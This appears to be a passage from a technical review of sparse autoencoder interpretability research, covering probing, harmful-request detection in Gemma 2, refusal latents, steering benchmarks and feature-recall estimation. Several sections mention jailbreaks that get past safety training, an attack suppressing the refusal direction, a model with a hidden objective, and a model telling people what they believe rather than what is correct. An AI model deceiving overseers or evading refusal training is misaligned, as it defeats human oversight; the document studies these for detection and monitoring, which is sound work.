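Matryoshka SAEs, which did best on the probing tasks in SAEBench, address absorption most directly. In their nested dictionaries, the smallest group of latents must reconstruct activations without help from the rest. Suppose this group includes the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". When the group reconstructs $p+c$, the squared error is 1 if the general latent is active at strength 1 and 2 if it is inactive. This difference in error can outweigh the 0.59 reduction in total strength from absorption. This works only if the two latents belong to different levels, since a specific latent in the smallest group could still absorb the general one. Peng and colleagues argue that large ordinary SAEs with suitable sparsity reduce the need for such built-in hierarchies.

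The cosine-scored encoder in *Size Doesn't Matter* addresses a different cause of missing features, which is that long activations get higher scores from a standard encoder and can use up most of the limited number of active latents. The new encoder gives latent $i$ with unit encoder vector $w_i$ a score proportional to

$$\|x\|^{a}\cos(x, w_i)$$

before adding a bias, where $x$ is the activation after subtracting the decoder's constant. Training chooses the exponent $a$. A value of 1 would give the standard score, but in Qwen3 8B it settled at about 0.26.

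Both encoders explained about 77% of the variance, but only 8,661 latents in the standard dictionary had a counterpart in the cosine-scored one. The other 55,789 had 86% of their activity on the longest quarter of activations. When the researchers restricted both dictionaries to the shared latents, the cosine encoder's advantage in one-latent probing fell from 14.9 to 2.0 percentage points. Most of the advantage therefore came from latents that the standard SAE had not learned.

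The gain was smaller elsewhere (3.4 points in Gemma 2 2B) and disappeared in the deep layers of three models that use another kind of normalisation. The gain is also in average accuracy on topics such as language and programming code, so it does not show that there is less absorption. A latent can classify most examples correctly and still fail to activate on the few where a more specific latent activates instead.

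## Harmful intent: whether the dictionary version works better than the probe

A latent that misses some examples of a property could still be useful if it worked on text where an ordinary probe fails. This matters for detecting harmful requests, because users can phrase them in ways missing from the training data. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE latents had this advantage in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They wanted a task that people care about for its own sake, because there is no list of a language model's true features to check its latents against.

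### Why a few latents might generalise better

Smith and colleagues distinguish three things that a probe can pick up from its training examples. Noise is a pattern that holds only in those examples. A spurious correlation also holds in new examples from the same source, but not elsewhere. The true signal holds everywhere. With enough data a probe can ignore noise, so its performance on text from a different source or in a different style (out of distribution) depends on whether it relies on the true signal or on spurious correlations.

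They expected harmful intent to be a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and the SAE to have latents for them. A k-sparse probe could then use little else. An ordinary linear probe, which they call dense because it can use the whole activation, could also add up many weak cues that happen to separate the two classes in the training data.

### Detecting harmful requests in Gemma 2 9B

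The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Smith and colleagues labelled each prompt by what the user wanted, so a harmful request kept its label even if the model complied. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safety training. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

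This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 for validation. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks.

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap, and probes using about 20 latents fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on new examples from the same sources. But they were distinctly worse than the dense probe out of distribution, which was the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted.

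The sparse probes did worse than the dense probe on this task, but the dense probe scored so close to the maximum that they could hardly have beaten it. The experiment therefore can't show whether sparse probes would help on a task where dense probes fail.

The choice of dictionary could also have put the latents at a disadvantage. The original Gemma Scope dictionaries for the chat model were trained on general text formatted as user prompts, without the model's replies. After disappointing first results, Smith and colleagues suspected that these dictionaries had missed chat-specific features, so they trained new dictionaries on conversations and fine-tuned the existing ones. Both approaches helped by similar amounts, which agrees with what Kissane and colleagues found for refusal. But fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the dense probe, and adding the probe's training prompts to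 the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

In another experiment, Smith and colleagues removed the limit on the number of latents and trained a linear probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction. They compared it with a probe trained on the original activations. The table shows how much worse the probe trained on the reconstruction performed.

| Dictionary | Training data | Test data, same sources | Out of distribution |
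|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these are differences in AUROC, the original dictionary raised the share of misranked pairs on unfamiliar prompts from about one in 1,000 to one in 20. The loss on familiar prompts was tiny, so testing only on those would not have revealed the larger loss. The reconstruction lacked some of the information that helped on unfamiliar prompts, so using too few latents can't be the only reason the sparse probes were weaker.

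Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations, and guess that more than one applies. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, even with a perfect dictionary. The SAE may lack some of the relevant concepts or represent them poorly. It may also have latents for the spurious correlations, in which case training a sparse probe would not favour the true signal over them.

Missing or overly specific latents could produce this pattern. If a set of latents is active on 98% of the harmful training prompts and on no harmless ones, its AUROC is (1 + 0.98)/2, or 0.99, by the formula used earlier for Othello latents. If unfamiliar wording leaves the latents active on only 80% of harmful prompts, the AUROC falls to 0.90, a drop that could not be predicted from the training data.

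### Faults in the training data

The latents helped check the datasets. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca seemed to respond to question marks. Smith and colleagues read the prompts and found that Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. They also found formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before the main experiment.

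This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the dictionary, because without the cleaning the dense probe would presumably have relied on the same spurious cues and done worse out of distribution. Smith and colleagues think that if they had used only linear probes, they might never have noticed the question marks unless they had read the prompts by hand. Because the fault is in the data, an SAE for one model can also help clean a dataset for monitoring another.

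However, ordinary probes can reveal similar faults. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied a dataset for telling human text from text written by ChatGPT. An SAE latent that was mostly active on punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82, which led them to find that the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often. They then ran a logistic-regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it, too, was most active on punctuation. The SAE wasn't necessary for finding the fault, but it was more convenient because descriptions of its latents already existed.

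### Refusal latents on disguised requests

Yeo and colleagues report what looks like the opposite result. They trained probes on plainly worded harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on new plain harmful requests and on disguised ones that had got past the model's safety training. One probe used the activations of a single layer, and the other used only the refusal latents they had identified in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The probe using the latents had a higher average score in both models, 0.86 against 0.68 in Gemma and 0.75 against 0.51 in Llama.

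The labels explain most of the difference from the DeepMind result. Yeo and colleagues write that a probe that detects refusal should classify the disguised harmful requests as harmless, because the model does not refuse them. A random probe's scores in Gemma are consistent with this labelling. It scored 0 on the plain harmful requests and 1.0 on the disguised ones, as it would if it classified every request as harmless. Smith and colleagues would have labelled all of these requests harmful.

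If the scores are accuracies, reversing the labels of the disguised requests shows how the probes would have done under the DeepMind definition. The last column of the table gives the results.

| Model and probe | Plain requests, labelled harmful | Disguised requests, labelled harmless | Disguised requests, labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, activations | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Gemma, refusal latents | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
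| Llama, activations | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Llama, refusal latents | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Llama's dense probe called 97% of both kinds of request harmful. This is an excellent result for detecting harmful intent, though Yeo and colleagues describe it as overfitting to the harmful label. The refusal latents are better at predicting whether the model will refuse. The two probes could complement each other, since the model may comply with a request that the dense probe calls harmful but that hardly activates the refusal latents.

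The test also favoured the latents, which Yeo and colleagues had chosen for their closeness to the labelled refusal direction and their effect on refusal. The dense probe was trained only on plain requests, where harmfulness and refusal usually go together, so its training did not favour refusal over harmfulness. A fairer comparison would measure how far each activation lies along the refusal direction itself. Arditi and colleagues found that a similar attack strongly suppressed that direction in another model, so this measure might have done as well as the latents. Without this baseline, the test does not show that the dictionary improved on the known direction.

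### Scarce data, noisy labels and unfamiliar text

Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. The tasks ranged from recognising basketball players to judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Their study is not fully independent of the DeepMind one, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both, but it covers far more tasks and conditions.

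To avoid rewarding SAEs for the number of attempts, the comparison simulated a user who chose among five ordinary methods, such as logistic regression and small neural networks, by their scores on validation data. SAE probes were then added to the options to see whether the user's choices did better on the test data.

With plenty of balanced data, the user chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder.

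- **Scarce data.** They trained on between 2 and 1,024 examples. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any size.
- **Unbalanced classes.** Between 5% and 95% of the examples were positive. The result was the same.
- **Wrong labels.** They flipped up to half of the training labels. Because the validation labels were wrong too, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again the SAE probe had no meaningful advantage.
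- **Unfamiliar text.** They tested eight tasks on altered prompts, such as translations or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

A latent that matches a concept well can still fail on unfamiliar text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC was only 0.64 after the sentences were translated into French. Kantamneni and colleagues also gave the model the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent was less active on all of them than on the English phrase, and it was inactive on the French. It represented something narrower than the concept, which could not be discovered by testing in English alone.

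The result also depends on how strong the ordinary probes are. Earlier work at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets. SAE probes that read only the last token had won on 2.2% of datasets, and taking the maximum raised the figure to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still read only the last token. When the researchers added a baseline probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

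Incorrect labels did give one latent an advantage. Many labels are wrong in a widely used dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and a panel of three language models disagreed with 25% of a sample of them. On those sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the panel more often than logistic regression did. One likely reason is that the SAE learned the latent without the labels, so their errors could not distort it. Over all sentences, however, the two were about equally accurate, and logistic regression could also be used to find mislabelled examples.

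The online discussion of *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* contains an objection to using one layer for every task. A concept might need only a few latents at one layer and many at another, so choosing the wrong layer would hurt a sparse probe much more than a dense one. The objection is reasonable, since Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because the ordinary probes did best there. Trying the same set of layers for both the SAE probes and the ordinary probes would test it.

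### AxBench: detection and steering

A direction can be useful for steering even if it is a poor classifier. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both uses on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, at two layers each. They took the concepts from automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and had a language model write examples with and without each concept. The labelled methods used 144 examples per concept.

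For steering, another language model gave each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The table gives averages over both models and all layers. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights.

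| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent that the description came from | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference of means beat both SAE methods on both tests. But the SAE's low detection score of 0.695 partly reflects bad descriptions of its latents, because using labelled examples to choose a latent from the same dictionary raised the score to 0.917. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions favour individual words over more abstract concepts.

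The detection test may also be too easy. A classifier that only counted words did almost as well as the best-chosen latents, so a method could score highly by picking up words associated with harmful intent without representing the intent itself.

A method's detection score did not predict its steering score. The linear probe was nearly as good at detection as the difference of means but much worse at steering, which matches what Marks and Tegmark found for truth. Choosing latents with labelled examples made them much better at detection and slightly worse at steering. Prompting the model worked far better than steering with any of these directions, so the practical case for steering with them is weak.

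### Choosing latents that steer well

A latent that responds reliably to a topic in the input does not necessarily make the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right latents, and proposed an output score for selecting them. Jørgensen and Hansen describe this score as a proxy for a latent's ability to steer and use it in their reply to AxBench.

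Jørgensen and Hansen started from the latents they had matched to Stack Exchange tags, discarded those with low output scores and kept the 50 best matches for each site and layer. For each match, they tried a range of steering strengths on 20 instructions and used cross-validation so that they chose the strength and computed the score on different responses. The latents scored about as high as the LoRA result from AxBench on several sites, but still did worse than prompting.

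This shows that the original AxBench scores understate what some latents can do, but it is weaker evidence that SAEs outperform simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen tested concepts for which they had already found a good latent, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions. Prompting also scored higher on the simpler concepts, so they may have been easier for every method. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA and difference-of-means results from AxBench and did not run either method on their own concepts. A direct comparison would compute a difference of means from the same tagged posts and tune its strength in the same way.

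Jørgensen and Hansen also checked whether the improvement arose only because the judge model recognised the latents' labels more easily. Only the rating for whether a text included the concept depends on the label. On that rating, the latents nearly matched prompting, while randomly chosen latents with their usual descriptions still fell clearly short of it. Better label recognition therefore does not fully explain the improvement.

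The output score helped modestly. Even without it, the latents that Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones, including when both groups kept their original descriptions. Matching latents to tags therefore seems to find latents that affect the output, although choosing latents by detection did not improve steering in AxBench. It is unclear whether the two studies tuned the steering strength differently. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a strength for each match and write that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues say they chose one for each concept.

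Better selection can thus make a dictionary more useful, but it relies on labelled data, as the difference of means does. Researchers who select this way are using the dictionary as a source of candidate directions for concepts they already have in mind.

### What sparse probing can test

Sam Marks, who wrote *The Geometry of Truth* with Tegmark, objects to treating the probing results as evidence about how well SAEs decompose activations. He thinks that even with a perfect SAE, sparse probes might not generalise much better than dense ones. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts.

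The algebra supports him. If a dictionary rebuilds every activation exactly, then $x = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$, and a dense probe with weights $w$ computes

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot b + \sum_i (w \cdot d_i)\, z_i.$$

The dense probe is therefore a probe on the latents, with weight $w \cdot d_i$ on latent $i$. A k-sparse probe sets all but $k$ of these weights to zero. This helps if the concept depends on only a few latents. If harmful intent covers a hundred kinds of harm, each with its own latent, a probe limited to 20 latents will miss most of them, however good the dictionary is.

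A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts. People also need to detect harmful intent, so a method that can't isolate it is less useful whatever the reason. This is a fair point about usefulness, but it doesn't answer the objection about decomposition.

The DeepMind experiment on reconstructions is less vulnerable to the objection. A perfect dictionary would reproduce the activations exactly, so a probe would perform equally well on its reconstructions. The loss of 0.048 out of distribution is therefore a defect of the SAE itself. Korznikov and colleagues also measured the decomposition directly, in synthetic tests where most SAE types missed over 90% of the known features, although real activations may be easier or harder to decompose.

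Another commenter pointed out that a model's concept of harm may differ from the one in a benchmark, and suggested using latents to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. Yeo and colleagues ran a similar test and their latents did well, but they would have to be compared with the refusal direction to show whether the dictionary helped.

Marks would accept a test in which people rely on their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. In earlier work, he and his colleagues used this approach to remove gender from an occupation classifier without labelled data that isolated gender. A later result showed that deleting gendered words from the text also works well. Marks says this makes him less confident that the method would work on harder problems, though he still thinks it could help where nobody can collect data that separates the property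 a classifier should use from the one it should ignore.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind, with a language model in place of a person. For three of the tasks on which SAE probes generalised badly, they had OpenAI's o1 rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. On two tasks, keeping only the top latent raised the AUROC on unfamiliar text, by 0.024 and 0.052, but this recovered only a small part of the drop from familiar text. In one of these two, the "living room" task, o1 correctly ranked the latent described as "mentions of living rooms" first and one about scientific experiments last, but the description gave no indication that the top latent did not respond to French.

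## What rediscovery says about recall and about new findings

The table compares six properties that researchers studied with labels and then looked for in a dictionary. The "Guidance" column lists what they used to find the latents.

| Property | First labelled finding | Closest dictionary match | Guidance | Missed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Difference of means, Arditi and colleagues, 2024 | One latent in a small Qwen model, with slightly more effect on refusals than the labelled direction | Known direction and labelled prompts | A close match in the dictionary trained on web text | Latents for kinds of harm |
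| Truth | Probe of Azaria and Mitchell, 2023 | None published with a score | Labels that selected and weighted latents | A latent for truth in general | Latents for known and unknown names |
| Sentiment | Sentiment neuron, Radford and colleagues, 2017 | An anger latent that steered better than the known vector on one prompt | The word "Anger" | Unknown, since nobody seems to have compared a latent with the sentiment direction | Directions for spaces inside a steering vector |
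| Board positions | Probes on OthelloGPT, 2022 and 2023 | Othello coverage of 0.52 and reconstruction of 0.95, against 0.99 for probes | Complete list of board features | Single latents for many squares | Latents for runs of discs |
| First letters | Logistic regression, Chanin and colleagues, 2024 | F1 of 0.81 for "starts with S" in one dictionary | Similarity to each letter's probe | Words such as "short" | Separate latents for "l" and "L" |
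| Harmful intent | Linear probe, Smith and colleagues, 2025 | About 20 latents, almost perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones | Labelled prompts | Information that helps on unfamiliar prompts | A fault in the training data |

In every row, the researchers already had a direction, labels or at least a word to search with, so none of the matches shows that someone reading through the dictionary would have found the property without that help. The matches are better evidence of recall, the share of a model's features that a dictionary contains.

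### Known features are not a random sample

An SAE is trained without labels, so it isn't more likely to learn refusal than some unnamed property just because people have a word for refusal. If a dictionary contains most of the features people found by other means, it might contain a similar share of the features nobody has found.

This follows only if the known features are a fair sample of all features, and they probably aren't. To find a direction with labels, researchers must name the property, collect dozens of examples and see a clear difference in the activations. Such properties tend to be common or to affect activations strongly, which also makes an SAE more likely to learn them. In Peng and colleagues' theory of atomic features, dictionaries recover the most common features first as they grow. *Position* (2025), a paper on how consistently SAEs learn the same features, reports that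 more frequent features are more reproducible, especially in larger dictionaries.

Suppose a model has 1,000 features, of which 100 are easy and 900 are hard. A dictionary contains 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. People have used labelled data to find 100 of the features, 90 easy and 10 hard.

| | All features | In the dictionary | Known from labels | Known and in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
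| Easy | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Hard | 900 | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 | 100 | 82 |

The dictionary contains 82% of the known features but only 18% of all features. It contains 98 of the 900 unknown features, or 11%, which is the most important figure for anyone worried about what they have overlooked.

In general, let $p$ be the probability that a feature is in the dictionary and $q$ the probability that people know it from labels. If the two events are independent for any given feature, the expected recall on the known list is about

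$$\frac{E[pq]}{E[q]} = E[p] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,q)}{E[q]}.$$

The first term is the true recall, and the second is the bias. In the example, the covariance is 0.064 and $E[q]$ is 0.1, so the bias is 64 percentage points. The bias would disappear if the features that are easy for people to find were no easier than others for the SAE to find.

A complete list of features avoids this bias. Researchers had such a list for Othello and for the synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues. An early count for Othello found single latents for at most 33 of 180 board features, and most SAE types recovered fewer than one in ten of the synthetic features. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), none of 200 SAEs recovered all 256 features of a synthetic dataset. In one series of runs that tested five sparsity penalties, an average of 23 features (9%) had a latent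 with a cosine similarity to the feature of at least 0.90 at the best penalty.

These low figures are consistent with hand-picked lists overstating recall, but they don't measure by how much. Synthetic features may be harder to recover than real ones, and requiring one latent per feature is strict, as the much higher Othello reconstruction score shows.

### Counting features as biologists count fish

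Capture-recapture, a method for estimating the size of animal populations, relies on the same reasoning. A biologist catches and marks $n_1$ fish, releases them, later catches $n_2$ fish and counts the $m$ that carry a mark. If the marked share of the second catch is the same as the marked share of the population, the size of the population is about

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Statisticians also estimate the number of people this way, using two lists such as a census and a follow-up survey. In the example, the known features are one list and the features in the dictionary are the other. The estimate is 100 × 180 / 82, or about 220 features, but the true number is 1,000.

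The estimate is too low because the lists are not independent. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) describes this as a common problem in public health and demography, where people on one list are often more likely to be on the other. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (Chatterjee and Bhuyan, 2019) explains that this can happen even if neither list influences the other, because some individuals are easier than others to record on both lists. These individuals are also over-represented on each list. According to *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016), the share of a sample made up of individuals with capture probability $p$ is proportional to $p$ times their share of the population.

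If only one list is uneven, the estimate has no such bias. Suppose people knew 100 random features, 10 easy and 90 hard. The dictionary would contain 9 of the easy ones and 9 of the hard ones, and the estimate would be 100 × 180 / 18, which is exactly 1,000.

Known features can also influence how researchers train a dictionary. Smith and colleagues, for example, trained their dictionary on conversations after getting poor results for harmful intent. Nobody can do this for a feature they don't know is missing, so such repairs raise recall more reliably for known features than for others.

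One remedy is to estimate the size of each group separately. This gives 90 × 90 / 81 = 100 easy features and 10 × 90 / 1 = 900 hard ones. Both estimates are correct, but the second depends on a single match. Two matches by chance would have lowered it to 450, and with no matches there would be no estimate. Researchers would also need to sort features into easy and hard without using the dictionary. They might use how often a concept occurs in text, as Templeton and colleagues did when they looked for the London boroughs.

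A third list is another option, since two lists alone can't reveal whether they are dependent. A review of French health databases, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, strongly recommends using at least three. Let $x_{110}$ be the number of individuals on the first and second lists but not the third, and so on. A standard formula, which Chatterjee and Bhuyan describe, then estimates the number missing from all three as

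$$\hat x_{000} = \frac{x_{111}\,x_{001}\,x_{100}\,x_{010}}{x_{101}\,x_{011}\,x_{110}}.$$

The formula allows any two lists to be dependent but assumes no further interaction among all three. Suppose the third list is a second dictionary with the same chances of containing easy and hard features as the first. From the expected counts, the formula estimates about 3,130 missing features when there are really 721, which gives a total of about 3,400 instead of 1,000. This estimate is too high by a factor of more than three, whereas the two-list estimate was too low by a factor of more than four. The assumption fails because easy features are more likely than hard ones to appear in each list, and this failure can't be detected from the lists alone.

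The estimate needs no labels if it uses two dictionaries trained from different random seeds. For the Llama 3 8B dictionaries, with about 131,000 latents and a 30% overlap, the formula gives about 440,000 features. This estimate is too low if both runs are more likely to find common features. It is too high if many latents are not real features of the model but, for example, combinations of them, because the method assumes that every latent is a real feature.

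*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared dictionaries trained with nine different seeds and found that the number of latents unique to one dictionary fell slowly as more seeds were included. This could be because the model has a long tail of rare features or because each run produces its own arbitrary latents, and overlap alone isn't enough to determine which.

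### What a miss can mean

When a search finds no latent for a known direction, the dictionary may have failed to learn one. The model may also represent the property in a way that doesn't correspond to a single latent. For example, its representation of truth seems to depend on whether a statement contains a negation. Or the label may cover several separate properties that the probe adds together, which may be the case for harmful intent.

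A linear probe can explain much more of a label's variance than the best single latent even when the dictionary has no fault, because the label may combine several properties. If a label is the sum of $m$ uncorrelated latents with equal variance, a linear probe explains all of its variance, while the best single latent explains $1/m$, or 10% for ten latents.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate some of these explanations. It examines PolarBERT, a physics model that estimates the direction each neutrino came from using light pulses recorded by the IceCube detector in the Antarctic ice. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the final layer's summary of each event, a vector of 256 numbers. They counted a latent as validated only if it separated two kinds of event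 on held-out data and still did so after they matched the events for other properties, such as the number of pulses and the total charge.

A linear probe predicted the error in the model's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single SAE latent passed validation for that error. Poor reconstruction is unlikely to be the reason, because the SAE explained 99.4% of the variance. Replacing the vector with its SAE reconstruction changed the estimated direction by 0.65° on average, compared with 56° for replacing it with its mean.

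The probe probably combined several properties. An event can be hard to reconstruct because it is dim, because it contains many noise-prone pulses, or for other reasons. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues later trained a small network to predict the error from the same vector, and its predictions depended on a latent for bright, low-noise events and on related latents. A dictionary can therefore lack a latent for "large error" but still represent some of its causes.

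They also looked for the depth of an event in the detector. No latent in the final layer passed, and the best had an AUROC of 0.598. One in the second layer had an AUROC of 0.986. So the model did represent depth clearly, but searching only the final layer would have missed it.

The dictionary kept most of the information about an event's shape but spread it across many latents. A probe on all the latents was as accurate as one on the original activations for an event's duration, its spread in depth and how closely its pulses followed a line. It was somewhat less accurate for how concentrated the charge was. The best single latents explained only 5% to 36% of the variance in these four measures. Getting within 10% of the full probe's performance took 32 latents for duration and 128 or more for the others. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues note that their greedy search for latents may overstate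 how many are needed.

When no single latent matches a labelled property, these results suggest first comparing a probe's performance on the SAE's reconstruction and on the original activations. If the probe does worse on the reconstruction, as in the harmful-intent experiment, the dictionary has lost information. If it does equally well, researchers can try other layers and seeds, then split the label into narrower classes and search for each one. A property that still needs many latents may not be a unit in the model, in which case the dictionary would be describing the model correctly despite a low recall score.

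### Known concepts as inputs and unknown ones as answers

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that SAEs often do worse than simpler methods on known concepts but argue that SAEs are especially good for discovering unknown ones. People have to specify a concept before they can detect it or steer with it, but when they ask what makes readers click on a headline, the concept is what they are trying to find. A dictionary gives them a manageable list of candidates, which a probe can't do.

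They cite a study in which Movva and others trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, picked the latents that best predicted how many readers engaged, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly, topic modelling or counting phrases, and raters found the hypotheses more helpful. In another of their examples, from a study that used a method closely related to SAEs, a language model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Right after that line, units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions supported this.

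However, Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if researchers can't say beforehand that it answers their question, even if the concept itself is familiar. "Surprise" would count if nobody knew that it predicted clicks. Finding an unexpected role for a familiar concept is useful, but it is less of a discovery than finding a concept that nobody has thought of. Movva worked on both the headline study and the position paper, so a replication by another group would strengthen the case.

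Neel Nanda, who works on the DeepMind team, holds a similar view with more reservations. In an online exchange with Marks, he wrote that most of the good applications of SAEs are in "hypothesis generation and discovery". He leaned towards making this the main focus of SAE research but could see good arguments against it. He explained that people had originally hoped SAEs would find unexpected concepts, represent them cleanly and, ideally, break activations down completely, but only the first still seemed promising to him. His doubts came from several failed applications and from known defects such as absorption and missing features, not just from the harmful-intent result.

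Marks estimates, without a calculation, that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value lies in discovering problems nobody anticipated. He sees more value in overseeing a model's reasoning when no data isolate the part that matters. For instance, a model might tell people either what it believes is correct or what they believe is correct, and it may be difficult to collect examples that separate the two. People then know which concept they are worried about but can't label examples of it. Another commenter doubted that this would happen often if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

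If Marks is right, the division into known and unknown concepts leaves out the important case of a known concept that no available data isolate. Finding a labelled direction requires such data, whereas someone can pick a latent by reading its description. But the description may not show where the latent fails, as with the "living room" latent.

Others in the discussion doubt that SAEs are the best way to generate hypotheses. One commenter compared them to clustering and other unsupervised methods, and thought it unclear whether they beat techniques that don't require access to a model's activations or substantial resources to train a dictionary. Marks gives the example of an auditing game, in which teams try to uncover a model's hidden objective. Searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to using an SAE there. The commenter added that such methods may stop being enough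 as models change, which would be a reason to keep working on interpretability.

The neutrino study includes a small comparison of this kind. Principal component analysis also found an axis running from bright, clean events to dim, noisy ones, without labels and with much less computation. It identified clean events with an AUROC of 0.846, compared with 0.911 for the best SAE latent, and identified noisy events about as well as the SAE. However, the SAE had separate latents for the two kinds of event. The headline study is better evidence for SAEs because it compared the hypotheses that each method produced.

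### Whether failures on known concepts carry over

An SAE has no information about which concepts people know, so whatever causes it to miss or split known concepts should affect unknown ones too. If known concepts are easier than average to recover, an SAE should do worse on unknown ones. Absorption is also harder to notice for an unfamiliar concept, because nobody would have a list of words on which the latent should be active.

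The opposing argument is that in most of the comparisons, the SAE lost to a method that used labels for the concept, and no such labels exist when the concept is unknown. One commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* accepted that the results mean little to someone who only wants to discover features. They could even mean that SAEs correctly describe the model's own concepts, which differ from the ones people test for. But the commenter still thought the results were bad news for the practical usefulness of SAEs.

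A latent can also help with discovery even if it makes too many errors to be a good detector. Suppose a latent is active on only half of the texts with some property, but the 20 texts on which it is most active all have it. It would miss half the cases as a detector, but someone who reads those 20 texts can guess the property and then check other texts for it directly. Peng and colleagues rely on this kind of check and point out that it no longer requires the latent.

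The check only catches wrong hypotheses. It can't reveal a concept for which the dictionary has no latent, so how much a failure on known concepts matters depends on what people want to do with the unknown ones.

A dictionary can have low recall and still yield many discoveries. In the example with 1,000 features, the dictionary contains only 18% of them, but 98 of those 180 are new. A researcher who wants a few unexpected ideas could be very satisfied with it, and its losing to a labelled probe would be little evidence against using it for that purpose.

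The same dictionary would be a poor basis for what Marks and others call "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on listing everything a model represents. It lacks 802 of the 900 unknown features, and finding no dangerous-looking latents in it gives little evidence about those. Training more dictionaries helps if their gaps are independent, but all of them could miss a feature that is too rare for a dictionary of that size.

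Marks argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough interpretability should be useful already. Smith and colleagues similarly expected that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. By that standard, the best evidence for SAEs would be a finding that other methods had missed.

### What the dictionaries added

The dictionary work on refusal comes closest to such a finding, because it traced refusals to latents for specific concepts such as scams and infectious disease.

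Zhao et al. and Joad et al. showed that labelled contrasts can make similar distinctions. Someone who suspects that Gemma refuses a request because it detects a scam could write a few dozen prompts about scams and a matching set that doesn't involve scams, then take the difference between the mean activations for the two sets.

The dictionary contributed the idea of scams, which Lee and colleagues had not specified beforehand. But a person could also read a prompt about getting a client to pay and guess that a safety-trained model might take it for a scam, or ask another language model for a list of possible reasons. Lee and colleagues don't report comparing the dictionary with either method. The concepts they found were all familiar, so these methods would have had a fair chance of finding them too.

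Kantamneni and colleagues compared a sparse dictionary latent with an ordinary probe on a fault in training data. The latent exposed the fault, but the probe pointed to it too, so the latent only saved them some effort.

The neutrino study had a practical benefit. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found that removing the latent for bright, clean events changed the error in PolarBERT's direction estimates by 0.034°, hardly more than removing unrelated latents did. The model contained information about event quality that its direction estimates barely used, which led them to train the network that predicts the error. Selecting the best 20% of events with this network gave a median error of 3.2°, compared with 20.2° when selecting by the best single detector measurement.

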